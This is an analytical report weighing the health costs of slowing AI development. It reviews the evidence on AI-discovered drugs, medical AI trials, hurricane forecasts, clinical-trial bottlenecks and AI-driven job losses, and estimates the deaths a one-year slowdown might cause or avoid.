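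Most drugs fail, so a list of failures is weak evidence by itself. These cases do fit the pattern in the success rates. Researchers can use AI to find a molecule that is safe and hits its target, but the molecule may still not help patients if researchers have misunderstood what causes the disease.

### Has a regulator approved an AI-discovered drug?

No regulator had approved an AI-discovered drug by late November 2026. *Number of Diseases Cured by AI*, a website that keeps a running count, listed none on 25 November among drugs approved in the United States or the European Union. The trackers at AIAIAI.FYI and IntuitionLabs also list none for the United States. The count depends on how "AI-discovered" is defined, since the FDA does not record whether AI helped to discover a drug. Khairil and colleagues, who use the looser term "AI-assisted", say that a limited number of such drugs have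 reached the market.

One late-stage success falls outside most definitions of an AI-discovered drug. Merck and Moderna have announced that a personalised cancer treatment met its goals in a Phase III trial, with patients who received it alongside Keytruda, an existing drug, going longer before their cancer returned or spread. AI helps choose which features of each patient's tumour to attack, which Primack and Rychlewski describe as more a decision about individual patients than the discovery of a drug. The trial's main measure, recurrence-free survival, is the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies, so it combines a proxy, recurrence, with deaths.

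A clearer link between AI and fewer deaths comes from baricitinib, an existing arthritis pill. In February 2020, Peter Richardson and colleagues at BenevolentAI and Imperial College London proposed it in *The Lancet* as a COVID-19 treatment, after using a machine-learning system to search medical knowledge. Researchers in the British RECOVERY trial later gave it to a randomly chosen half, approximately, of 8,156 patients in hospital with COVID-19. Within 28 days, 12 per cent of those on baricitinib had died, compared with 14 per cent of the others, or, before rounding, about one fewer death for every 80 patients. The FDA approved baricitinib for COVID-19 in 2022.

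In this case researchers did measure deaths, and AI may have helped prevent some. How many depends on how soon doctors would have tried baricitinib without AI. They were already testing other drugs that calm the immune system, so AI may have sped this up by only a few months, though that mattered in a pandemic.

### Protein designs from a general-purpose model

Almost all the AI in these drug projects was specialised software, but the dispute over pace is mostly about frontier models. OpenAI published more direct evidence on 24 November 2026. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* showed that the company's general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. In laboratory tests, some proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of binding for each of the five targets the company tried. Specialised models helped supply the sequences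 and choose which candidates to test. About 11 per cent of the designs bound, according to a UA.News summary of a report in *Nature*.

Binding to a target is an early step towards a medicine that saves lives. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a 2025 contest to design proteins against the Nipah virus, which can cause fatal brain inflammation. The organisers tested 1,026 designs, of which 99 bound to the target and none neutralised it. The contest used a different target and different tests from OpenAI's work, so its 10 per cent binding rate and OpenAI's 11 per cent cannot be used to rank the two sets of designs. But its results show that a protein can bind to its target without neutralising it. Any medicine from these designs would still need preclinical work and all three trial phases.

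### AI that doctors already use

Hospitals have adopted AI much faster than drug companies have produced medicines with it. The FDA authorised 258 AI medical devices in 2025, most through routes that do not require new clinical trials. Stanford HAI reports that only 2.4 per cent of devices with clinical studies had data from randomised trials. Many of the impressive results come from tests without patients. Microsoft's diagnostic system solved 85.5 per cent of difficult published cases, while doctors solved 20 per cent, but the doctors had to work without their usual tools. Programs that write up notes from a patient's visit have cut the time some doctors spend on notes by up to 83 per cent. That could free time for patients, but the figure does not measure effects on health.

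Some of the best evidence on AI in medicine comes from breast screening. In a Swedish trial called MASAI, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with AI or to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each scan. The AI rated each scan's risk, so that one radiologist could read most scans and two could read the riskiest. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* that screening found 338 cancers in the AI group (6.4 per 1,000 women) and 262 in the other group (5.0 per 1,000). False alarms were about equally common in both groups, and radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings in the AI group.

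Finding more cancers does not necessarily save lives, because some tumours grow too slowly to ever cause harm. A better proxy is the number of interval cancers, which are found between screenings. They include tumours that screening missed, and they tend to be more dangerous. In 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that women in the MASAI trial had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 when screened with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that AI was no worse, and it did. Nobody has yet measured the effect of AI screening on deaths, and the original mammography trials needed many years of follow-up to measure theirs.

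The evidence is similar for colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel with a camera. Hassan and colleagues (2023), in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, pooled 21 randomised trials with 18,232 patients. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 44 per cent of patients when AI pointed out suspicious spots, compared with 36 per cent without AI. AI made little difference to the detection of advanced growths, the ones most likely to become cancer. Adenoma detection is again a proxy for lives saved, and the small change in advanced growths suggests that the effect on deaths is much smaller than the overall increase in detection.

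A randomised trial of 150 people with diabetes tested a "digital twin", a computer model of an individual patient that guides treatment. After a year, 71 per cent had reached healthy blood sugar levels while safely reducing their medicines, according to Stanford HAI. High blood sugar damages the heart and kidneys over decades, so the result is promising, but the trial did not measure deaths. None of these studies covers the harm chatbots may do by giving bad medical advice.

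### Hurricane forecasts

AI can also save lives outside medicine by giving people more time to get out of the way of hurricanes. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. Google DeepMind's model makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models, as AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). The meteorologist Michael Lowry found that in the 2026 season up to 6 September, the model predicted storms' paths better than the center's official forecasts did, by up to 30 per cent five days ahead. It predicted their strength about as well as the official forecasts did.

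An extra day's warning could let a city evacuate more people and keep others from leaving unnecessarily. But these comparisons measure forecast error, which is a proxy for deaths. Deaths also depend on whether officials order an evacuation and whether residents have a car and somewhere to go.

The possible gain is also limited. The World Meteorological Organization estimates that tropical cyclones killed an average of 43 people a day over fifty years. About 173,000 people now die each day from all causes, so if perfect forecasts prevented every cyclone death, total deaths would fall by about one in 4,000. DeepMind's forecaster is a specialised model, so a slowdown limited to frontier AI need not affect it.

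## How soon could more capable AI lower death rates?

Companies found the drugs now in trials using weaker tools than the ones AI laboratories expect to build. Amodei made the best-known forecast of what stronger AI could do for health in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he predicts that AI could compress the biomedical progress of the next 50 to 100 years into five to ten.

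Amodei's period of rapid progress begins when what he calls powerful AI exists, meaning a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can direct experiments and work alone for weeks, and runs as millions of copies. In June 2026, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that such systems were likely if current trends held for another year or two. The period would then end between about 2032 and 2038, so part of it may fall outside the near term.

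### Amodei's reasoning

Amodei thinks that more than half of biology's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing method CRISPR. He believes that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, and that AI could do the work of those researchers.

Amodei has several reasons for thinking that talent determines how fast these discoveries are made. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck, and many began as small projects that nobody expected much from. Scientists could also have made some of them sooner. They had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize it could edit genes. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once. He does not expect a hundredfold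 speed-up, because some discoveries build on others and experiments on cells and animals take time however clever the experimenter is.

His evidence is a handful of famous successes, chosen with hindsight. They suggest that scientists overlook good ideas, but they don't show how many such ideas remain.

Amodei expects clinical trials to be less of an obstacle than many people think. He argues that most trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect a small benefit. Regulators cleared the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and he thinks a drug that works very well could get through the whole process in about a year.

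If all this happens, he expects doctors to be able to prevent or treat nearly every natural infectious disease, cure most genetic diseases and prevent Alzheimer's. He also thinks cancer cases and deaths could fall by 95 per cent or more, and the human lifespan could reach about 150 years. He warns that he used no rigorous method to make the list and that it will almost certainly be wrong in its details.

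His cancer forecast goes further than his own figures support. He notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2 per cent a year for decades. At that pace, they would fall by 64 per cent in 50 years and 87 per cent in 100, and a 95 per cent cut would take about 150 years. Cancer kills more than 188,000 people a week (about 9.8 million a year), according to Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*. Preventing 95 per cent of those deaths would reduce deaths from all causes by about 15 per cent.

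If the world's age-adjusted death rate kept falling at its average pace since 1950, it would drop by 53 per cent in 50 years and 78 per cent in 100, though much of the past decline came from cleaner water, better food and higher incomes. If AI halved annual deaths by the tenth year, a one-year delay would lead to about 32 million more deaths over the decade.

Regulators first approved a CRISPR-based treatment, for inherited blood disorders, in late 2023, about 11 years after scientists turned CRISPR into a gene-editing tool.

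### Why better drugs may not mean faster trials

In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei suggested that trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Ruxandra Teslo replied that he had confused a trial's chance of success with its speed. Teslo has a doctorate in genomics and co-founded the Clinical Trial Abundance project, which works to make trials faster and more common.

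About 10 per cent of drugs that enter trials succeed, and Teslo expects AI to raise that figure. But greater confidence in a drug does little to shorten its trial, because researchers must still recruit patients at many hospitals, satisfy regulators, and wait to see what happens to the patients.

How long a trial takes depends on the outcome it measures, called the endpoint. When the endpoint is death, organ failure or a broken bone, researchers have to follow patients until enough of these events have happened to compare the groups. Drugs against ageing are the extreme case, because showing that they lengthen life could mean following many people for decades.

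Teslo's main example is osteoporosis, which makes bones fragile. Researchers already have an unusually reliable way to choose drugs for it, because rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after menopause. Phase III trials of osteoporosis drugs succeed 83.7 per cent of the time, compared with 57.8 per cent across all diseases. Yet only two candidates remain in late-stage development. Few patients break a bone in any given year, so a Phase III trial typically needs 10,000 to 16,000 people, takes three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

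The cost of trials is probably not the whole explanation, because doctors can prescribe cheap generic drugs for osteoporosis, which makes new drugs less profitable. Teslo finds broader evidence in a 2015 study of cancer research. Regulators accept quick proxy measures in about 92 per cent of approvals for blood cancers, but in about half of those for solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112 per cent more private research money. The study also estimated that bringing a treatment to market one year sooner raises investment by 7 to 23 per cent. Even if AI found good candidates for every disease, companies might still favour the diseases with short trials.

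Teslo also argues that AI lacks the human data it would need to predict which drugs will work. Today's systems learn mostly from data on cells and animals, which are imperfect guides to people. AlphaFold could predict protein shapes because biologists had spent decades building a large, orderly archive of them. Transformer points out that no such archive exists for cancer, which includes more than 200 diseases. Measuring a cell's contents usually destroys it, so scientists cannot watch the same tumour cells become resistant to a drug.

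Amodei anticipated the argument about data. He pictures AI as a "virtual biologist" that designs and directs experiments and invents new measurement methods, so it could help collect the missing data. That is plausible for experiments on cells, which a laboratory can run by the thousand, but much less plausible for studies of lifespan. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that there is no practical way to scale up measurements of how long a primate lives.

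### Other obstacles between a discovery and a patient

In the 2025 podcast episode *Artificial intelligence is transforming how we discover and develop new medicines*, Jacob Trefethen and Saloni Dattani considered a medicine's whole route from discovery to delivery. Trefethen was funding medical research at the foundation Open Philanthropy at the time, and Dattani writes about the history and data of medicine. The table lists ten obstacles they discussed.

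| Obstacle | Why it slows medicines down | How much they expect AI to help |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a drug | Scientists do not understand many diseases | One of the most promising areas, especially for finding new uses for old drugs |
| Laboratory models | Animals often respond differently from people | Simulated cells are exciting but still at an early stage |
| Proof that the drug works | Trials can need thousands of patients and years of waiting | Some help with trial design and recruitment, little with the waiting |
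| Biomarkers, or measurable signs of disease | A sign may accompany a disease without causing it | AI can combine existing research, but scientists must still run experiments |
| Safety | Rare side effects appear only in large groups | Probably less than with proof that the drug works |
| Manufacturing | New kinds of treatment need expensive equipment | Little help with physical operations |
| Delivery | Some treatments need experts to give them or monitor patients | Economic growth, health systems and insurance matter more |
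| Funding | Companies earn little from antibiotics or tropical diseases | Better financial incentives matter more |
| Trust | Patients may refuse a good treatment | A wild card, since AI might give people better information |
| Ambition | Governments leave solvable problems unsolved | Political will and money matter more |

Neither of them expects AI to cure all disease within a decade. Trefethen considers himself more optimistic than the average scientist. He thinks AI agents working as scientists could bring progress that is hard to foresee, but that obstacles in manufacturing, delivery and funding would remain. He has since joined OpenAI, where he leads a programme giving more than $100 million to Alzheimer's research, according to the newsletter writer Packy McCormick.

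Egypt's campaign against hepatitis C supports Trefethen's point about ambition. More than 10 per cent of Egyptians probably carried the virus, and the country brought infections close to zero within a few years by screening people and treating them with existing drugs. Other countries could copy the campaign today without better AI.

High costs can keep patients from a treatment that works. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia gave a baby known as KJ a gene-editing treatment made for him alone. Winston Yan of the Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, says in Axios' *Medical breakthroughs collide with the health system* (2026) that a drug company could never recoup the cost of developing a drug for one patient. Yan suggests treating such therapies as hospital procedures. The most advanced treatments are also available mainly at a few big-city institutions, far from many of the people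 who need them.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *Medical AI isn't the bottleneck to medical progress* that the world economy is too small to support radically better medicine. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, but it helped few patients until wartime investment made mass production possible in the 1940s. This history supports Barnett's preference for general-purpose AI over specialised scientific tools. The three writers' company, Mechanize, builds training environments for such AI. Industries as large as the ones they describe would take years to build, though, so much of the loss from a slowdown would come more than ten years from now.

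### One drug from design to widespread use

Suppose a company begins work on a pill for heart failure in January 2027. The table compares a typical timetable with one in which much better AI helps at every stage.

| Stage | Typical time | With much better AI | What AI could shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design, then tests in cells and animals | 4 years | 1.5 years | Most of the design work and some tests |
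| Phase I | 1 year | 9 months | Paperwork and the choice of hospitals |
| Phase II | 2 years | 1.5 years | The search for suitable patients and the right dose |
| Phase III | 3.5 years | 3 years | Recruitment, but not the wait for outcomes |
| Application and FDA review | 1 year | 9 months | Drafting and checking documents |
| Approval to use by most patients | 5 years | 5 years | Very little |
| Total | 16.5 years | 12.5 years | |

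The typical times are based on Kazimi's four years for early research and Amodei's 7 to 8 years for the regulatory process. These times may be too short, since Bloomberg Law's *FDA Approval for AI-Designed Drugs Probably Isn't That Far Away* (2026) gives an average of about a decade for the trials alone. The shorter times in the third column are guesses.

The five-year wait after approval is also an assumption. In that time, doctors have to learn about the pill, insurers have to agree to pay for it, and patients have to get a diagnosis. The wait is usually longer in poorer countries. Combination drugs sharply reduced HIV deaths in rich countries from 1996, but most Africans who needed them had to wait more than a decade.

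On the typical timetable, the FDA approves the pill in mid-2038. With better AI, the FDA approves it in mid-2034, but most patients would still not have it two and a half years later, at the end of 2036. If Amodei is right that an excellent drug could pass through trials and approval in a year, the pill comes out in mid-2029 and reaches most patients by mid-2034. Whether much of the benefit comes within ten years therefore depends on how quickly trials can be done.

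*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) offers a general model in which AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit overall progress. For example, if AI made early research on the heart pill ten times faster and changed nothing else, the pill would take 7.9 years to reach approval instead of 11.5.

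This is compatible with Amodei's forecast, which is mainly of more discoveries rather than a shorter wait for each one. Companies could in principle develop ten times as many drugs at once, each taking eight years, and health would improve quickly after the first eight. But they would need far more trial sites, patients and money, and people in the drug industry do not expect growth on that scale soon. The TD Cowen survey suggests that the number of new development programmes could grow by more than 10 per cent in three to five years, according to Axios.

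Most drugs that will reach the market before about 2034 are probably already in development, so slowing AI now would barely affect their design. New uses for existing drugs could come sooner, because doctors already know much about their safety. Baricitinib became a COVID-19 treatment that way.

### Three ways to shorten the wait

Better drug candidates would fail less often, which could save more time than Teslo's argument suggests. Suppose a company tests candidates for a disease one at a time, and each failure takes four years. At a 10 per cent success rate, it should expect nine failures, or 36 years, before a success. At 50 per cent, it should expect one failure, or four years. The real saving would be smaller because companies test several candidates at once, but patients could still get an effective drug much sooner even if each trial took as long as before. So far, however, AI-discovered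 drugs have done no better than others in Phase II, where most candidates fail.

Trials could also be smaller if drugs had larger effects. Suppose 10 per cent of patients on the usual treatment die within a year. By common statistical standards, researchers need about 3,200 patients in each group to detect the benefit of a drug that cuts this to 8 per cent, but only about 130 for one that cuts it to 2 per cent. Hospitals can recruit the 260 patients needed for the second trial much faster than the 6,400 needed for the first.

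But the patients still have to be followed for the year. The COVID-19 vaccine trials ended quickly partly because the virus was infecting so many people that a difference between the groups soon appeared. Trials must also be large enough to reveal rare side effects. To be 95 per cent sure of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one person in 1,000, researchers must give the drug to about 3,000 people. Doctors may accept a smaller trial when patients would otherwise die soon, but not for a pill that millions of healthy people would take for decades.

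AI could also make trials smaller by choosing participants better. Researchers at the University of Cambridge used it to divide people in an Alzheimer's drug trial into those with slowly and quickly progressing disease, to look at the drug's effect on each group. Its predictions were three times as accurate as standard clinical assessments. Choosing participants this way could cut the cost of trials, but drugs would still need time to slow a disease.

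Governments could also change the rules for approving drugs. Amodei warns that without reform, AI will "jam or overload" the approval system. He wants regulators to set standards now for accepting AI predictions of a drug's toxicity and dose, and for comparing treated patients with simulated or historical ones instead of recruiting a full control group. He also wants them to accept more proxies, known in trials as surrogate endpoints.

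Surrogate endpoints could save years, but proving that they work requires long trials. Scientists spent 12 years getting bone density accepted as an endpoint for osteoporosis trials. Teslo blames that delay on scattered data, weak funding and a slow approval process rather than a lack of scientific ability. Regulators who accept a poor surrogate may approve drugs that harm people, as happened with the heart-rhythm drugs of the 1980s. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) therefore recommends testing the models behind an approval against real patients' outcomes and monitoring drugs after approval.

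Teslo would begin with the small early trials that produce human data. In Australia, most of these can start once an ethics committee approves them and the sponsor notifies the regulator, without a second scientific review. Industry leaders told her informally that Australian sites can start giving patients drugs in about half the time American sites take.

Faster approval would raise the cost of delaying AI, because more AI-designed drugs would reach patients within ten years.

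### How much of a one-year slowdown would patients feel?

A one-year slowdown in AI would probably delay the health gains AI brings in the next ten years by two to nine months, or roughly 20 to 75 per cent of the length of the slowdown. That range combines rough guesses about three kinds of benefit.

A one-year slowdown in AI could delay new drugs by the full 12 months if trial sites have room for every good candidate, or by about three months if candidates are already waiting for trials. It would also give researchers another year to collect human data, which later AI could learn from more quickly.

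For new uses of existing drugs and better-run trials, a delay of three to nine months seems reasonable, because today's models can already do some of the work. For AI that helps doctors diagnose and treat patients, the delay might be one to six months, because hospitals don't yet make full use of the models they can already buy. The overall range gives the three benefits equal weight. The delay would be close to 12 months if Amodei is right that trials will soon stop being a serious obstacle.

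If AI would otherwise prevent 5 per cent of deaths by the tenth year, the range implies that a one-year slowdown would lead to about 0.6 to 2.4 million more deaths over the decade, before subtracting any harms the slowdown avoided. Both the 5 per cent and the pass-through are uncertain, so the true loss could be well outside 0.6 to 2.4 million.

The evidence for the pass-through range is weak. No one appears to have published an estimate of pass-through in medicine, and there is no past slowdown in AI to test the range against. The equal weights were chosen for convenience, and a single figure can't reflect the large differences between diseases. A drug for an infection that kills within weeks can be tested quickly, while a drug that prevents dementia may need a decade of testing.

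Expert forecasts also leave the timing uncertain. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that most of its panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' predictions. The experts disagreed widely with one another and were individually very unsure of their own answers, and each of these accounted for roughly half of the variation in the forecasts.

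## Does faster AI raise living standards before it costs people their work?

Besides speeding up medicine, faster AI could save lives by making people richer. In the near term, it matters whether output grows before jobs disappear. If it does, governments and families will have more money to support people who lose their work. If not, those people may spend years without a wage.

### Output and productivity

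AI has so far raised American output mainly through companies' spending on it. They are putting about $840 billion a year into data centers and the equipment inside them, about 2.5 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) simulated the economy with and without this buildout, using a model that Federal Reserve staff use for forecasting. He found that it had raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent by the third quarter of 2026, because about three-quarters of the extra investment goes to imports, which add nothing to GDP. Including the accompanying rise in share prices, the gain is about 0.6 per cent.

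That is worth roughly $200 billion a year, or $600 for each American, but much of it could vanish if the boom ended. In Furman's simulation, an end to both the buildout and the share gains would cut growth by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second. The estimate leaves out gains from people using AI to work better. Furman thinks these gains have begun but calls the signs of them "debatable and not large".

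Lasting rises in living standards depend on those gains, which economists measure as productivity, or output per hour of work. US productivity growth doubled in 2025, and the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson believes this marks the start of a "harvest phase" in which the gains arrive, according to Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*. But Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, attribute the recent pickup mostly to factors that predate generative AI, though they expect AI to have large effects eventually.

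Brynjolfsson proposes that productivity follows a J-curve. Companies first spend time and money reorganising around a new technology, so their measured productivity may fall before it rises. Prices can also rise in the meantime. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's research blog, estimates that six large AI firms committed roughly $300 billion to investment in 2025, and reports that the resulting demand is now making consumer electronics more expensive. Households are therefore paying some of the boom's costs before they see most of its benefits.

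Experiments on single tasks show larger gains. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), reports that an AI assistant raised productivity at a call center by 15 per cent, and that novices and less skilled agents resolved 30 per cent more problems an hour. Programmers in another experiment finished their tasks 56 per cent faster. But less skilled entrepreneurs in Kenya earned less after following an AI assistant's generic advice.

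Such gains barely show up in national figures because most companies use AI lightly or not at all. In a Census Bureau survey cited by SIEPR, about 20 per cent of US firms used AI. Larger firms are more likely to use it, so the share of workers affected is higher. Even so, 80 per cent of executives in an Atlanta Fed survey said AI had not yet changed their headcount or improved productivity.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

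The best-known evidence that AI is already reducing employment comes from payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed a fixed set of American firms that use the payroll company ADP, with 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, then compared employment in more and less exposed occupations for workers of each age.

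Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11 per cent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the other three groups it grew by about 10 per cent. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15 per cent a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

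Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent over the same period, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed occupations, so there was no mass displacement. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines occurred mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

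Brynjolfsson's team does not claim that AI caused the gap. Employment in more and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. When the researchers adjusted for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed groups shrank from about 18 percentage points to 9. It is unclear whether this adjustment removed a false effect of AI or part of a real one, because AI is good at the written, teachable work that graduates do. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys.

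*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) finds a similar pattern in Census Bureau records by comparing industries within each state. In the fifth of industries most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 per cent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. Tucker estimates that interest-rate changes may explain up to a quarter of the relative decline.

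AI seems unlikely to have started the fall, because few companies were using it in late 2022 and the models of the time could do little office work. SIEPR points to two papers, including EIG's *Looking for the Ladder*, which found that hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after the Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022 but before ChatGPT came out. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) makes the same case in its title. Rising rates and over-hiring during the pandemic probably explain much of the early decline, but they explain less well why the gap was still widening in mid-2026, long after rates had peaked.

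### Studies that find little or no effect

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked large surveys of chatbot use in Denmark to official records of pay and hours. Most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbots, and workers said the tools made them more productive. But two years after ChatGPT's release, it found no change in earnings or hours and ruled out effects larger than 2 per cent. The data end before companies began using today's far more capable AI agents.

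Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, use newer data from the monthly US government survey behind the unemployment rate. They studied recent graduates in June, July and August 2026, when most of them look for their first job. The graduates' unemployment rate was no higher than usual for summer, and it had not risen significantly compared with the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but had not been looking for one did not change the result.

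A graduate who hoped to write software but works in a café counts as employed, so young people could lose good entry-level jobs without becoming unemployed. This may reconcile the payroll and survey findings. If so, the damage so far is more to careers and pay than to the number of people in work.

SIEPR found that among workers of all ages, unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed occupations and 0.85 points in the least exposed. Firms that bought AI tools increased their staff by 10 per cent over the next two years, although growing firms may be more likely to buy them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply after ChatGPT's release, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24 per cent.

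Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature. That seems too cautious for young workers, since two sets of administrative records now show fewer of them entering jobs exposed to AI, but it is fair for the workforce as a whole. Neither large productivity gains nor mass job losses have yet appeared, so the record can't show which would come first if AI improved faster.

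### Why pace matters apart from scale

In 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. SIEPR argues that such a change would be a very different problem over three years than over twenty. Workers can retrain, move and retire only so quickly, and new kinds of jobs take time to appear.

Suppose AI eliminates 15 million jobs in a country with 100 million workers, and everyone who loses a job needs two years to find another. Suppose also that 375,000 (2.5 per cent) of the workers in those jobs retire each year, and employers close their posts without dismissing anybody.

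| | Over 3 years | Over 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs that disappear each year | 5 million | 1 million |
| Jobs that disappear through retirement, in total | 1.1 million | 5.6 million |
| Workers dismissed, in total | 13.9 million | 9.4 million |
| Workers dismissed each year | 4.6 million | 0.6 million |
| People out of work at the same time | 9.3 million | 1.3 million |

The same number of jobs disappear in both cases, but in the fast case about seven times as many people are out of work at once. The total time people spend out of work differs much less, at about 28 million years in the fast case and 19 million in the slow one, because each job search takes two years in both.

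The search for a new job would probably take longer when more people were competing for the same openings. If this stretched the average search to three years, all 13.9 million workers dismissed in the fast case would be out of work at the end of the third year. Hiring was already weak in 2025, when US job creation was close to zero, according to *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, a speech by a Federal Reserve governor (Barr, 2026).

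Slower displacement has drawbacks too. Employers who shrink by not replacing people who leave protect their current staff but leave fewer openings for newcomers, a pattern similar to the one in the payroll data. Any extra output from AI would also arrive more slowly, leaving less money for everyone, including people who lose their jobs.

Slowing AI development would not necessarily spread out job losses. If a model came out a year later and companies adopted it just as quickly, the workers it displaced would gain a year's wages, but as many people would be out of work at once unless governments or employers had used the year to prepare. Companies would also keep adopting existing models during the delay, and many have barely started.

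### What losing a job does to health

Losing a job can shorten a person's life. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, matched the employment and earnings records of Pennsylvania workers in the 1970s and 1980s to US death records for 1980 to 2006. Among men who had held their jobs for a long time, death rates in the year after displacement were 50 to 100 per cent higher than expected. The effect shrank quickly, but after 20 years their death rates were still 10 to 15 per cent higher. If that increase lasted for life, a man displaced at 40 would lose 1.0 to 1.5 years of life expectancy.

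People in poor health are more likely to lose their jobs, so simply comparing employed and unemployed people would exaggerate the harm of job loss. Mass layoffs allow a more reliable comparison because a company that dismisses a large part of its workforce also dismisses many healthy people.

Later studies mostly agree that job loss raises the risk of death, but they differ on how much and for whom. *Does Job Loss Shorten Life?* (Eliason and Storrie, 2009) covers everyone who lost a job when a Swedish workplace closed in 1987 or 1988. It found that men's risk of dying rose by 44 per cent in the first four years, with no increase among women and none in the longer run. *The Long-Term Effect of Job Loss on Mortality* (Song and Lim, 2020) followed 3,494 workers at state-owned companies in China during mass layoffs and found that those who lost their jobs died at 1.5 times the rate of the others.

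*Layoff experience in adulthood and all-cause mortality among US adults, 1979-2022* (Yu, Kezios and colleagues, 2025) counted layoffs among 7,234 Americans over 33 years and deaths over the next ten years. People with one layoff had about 19 extra deaths per 10,000 people each year, and those with two or more had about 33. These estimates are very uncertain, with a range of about 1 to 36 extra deaths after one layoff, and poor health may have caused some of the layoffs.

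Studies of whole economies, by contrast, find that total death rates tend to fall slightly in recessions, even though deaths from suicide, overdose and alcohol rise. People drive less, for example, so fewer die on the roads. Both findings can be true, because people who lose their jobs may die sooner while others benefit from a slower economy.

### How many deaths might displacement cause?

Suppose that one million middle-aged workers lose their jobs to AI, and that about 5,000 of them would otherwise die each year. On Sullivan and von Wachter's figures, displacement would add 2,500 to 5,000 deaths in the first year. It would then raise deaths by 10 to 15 per cent, or 500 to 750 a year, for the next nine years. The total is about 7,000 to 12,000 extra deaths over ten years. This is probably a little low, since the increase in the early years would be above 15 per cent. The central estimate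 from Yu's team would give about 19,000.

If every million dismissals leads to 7,000 to 12,000 extra deaths over the following decade, the 13.9 million dismissals in the fast case would lead to roughly 100,000 to 165,000 extra deaths. The 9.4 million in the slow case would lead to about 65,000 to 110,000, and many of those deaths would fall outside the near term.

By the low estimate, a one-year delay in medicine would cause about 0.6 million more deaths over the decade. To save as many lives through jobs alone, a one-year slowdown in AI would have to prevent some 50 to 85 million dismissals, not just postpone them. If AI does less for health than that estimate assumes, the slowdown would have to prevent proportionally fewer dismissals.

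These figures may not apply well to job losses from AI. The Pennsylvania workers were men with long service, many of them in permanently shrinking industries. In the United States, losing a job often also means losing health insurance. A displaced office worker with savings and a degree might cope better, or might do worse if AI has taken over the whole occupation and no employer needs those skills. The people most affected by AI so far are in their early twenties, when few people die, and most of them have missed out on a job rather than lost one. None of these mortality studies measured the effect of missing out on a job.

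### Can growth and benefits make up for lost jobs?

People who favour speed can reply that richer societies have lower death rates, so faster growth would prevent more deaths than job losses cause. Modest growth would be enough to do this. A country with 100 million workers might have 200 million people and about 1.5 million deaths a year. In the fast case, displacement would add about 10,000 to 16,000 deaths a year, or around 1 per cent. Death rates are already falling by about 1.5 per cent a year, so AI-driven growth would offset those deaths if it put the country five to nine months ahead of that trend.

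The reply is weaker if we count years of life instead of deaths. A middle-aged man who dies after a layoff may lose 30 years, while much of the benefit of lower death rates goes to people in their eighties. The reply also assumes that the new income reaches people whose health it would improve, but much of the gain so far has gone to shareholders. According to Furman, seven companies account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT's launch.

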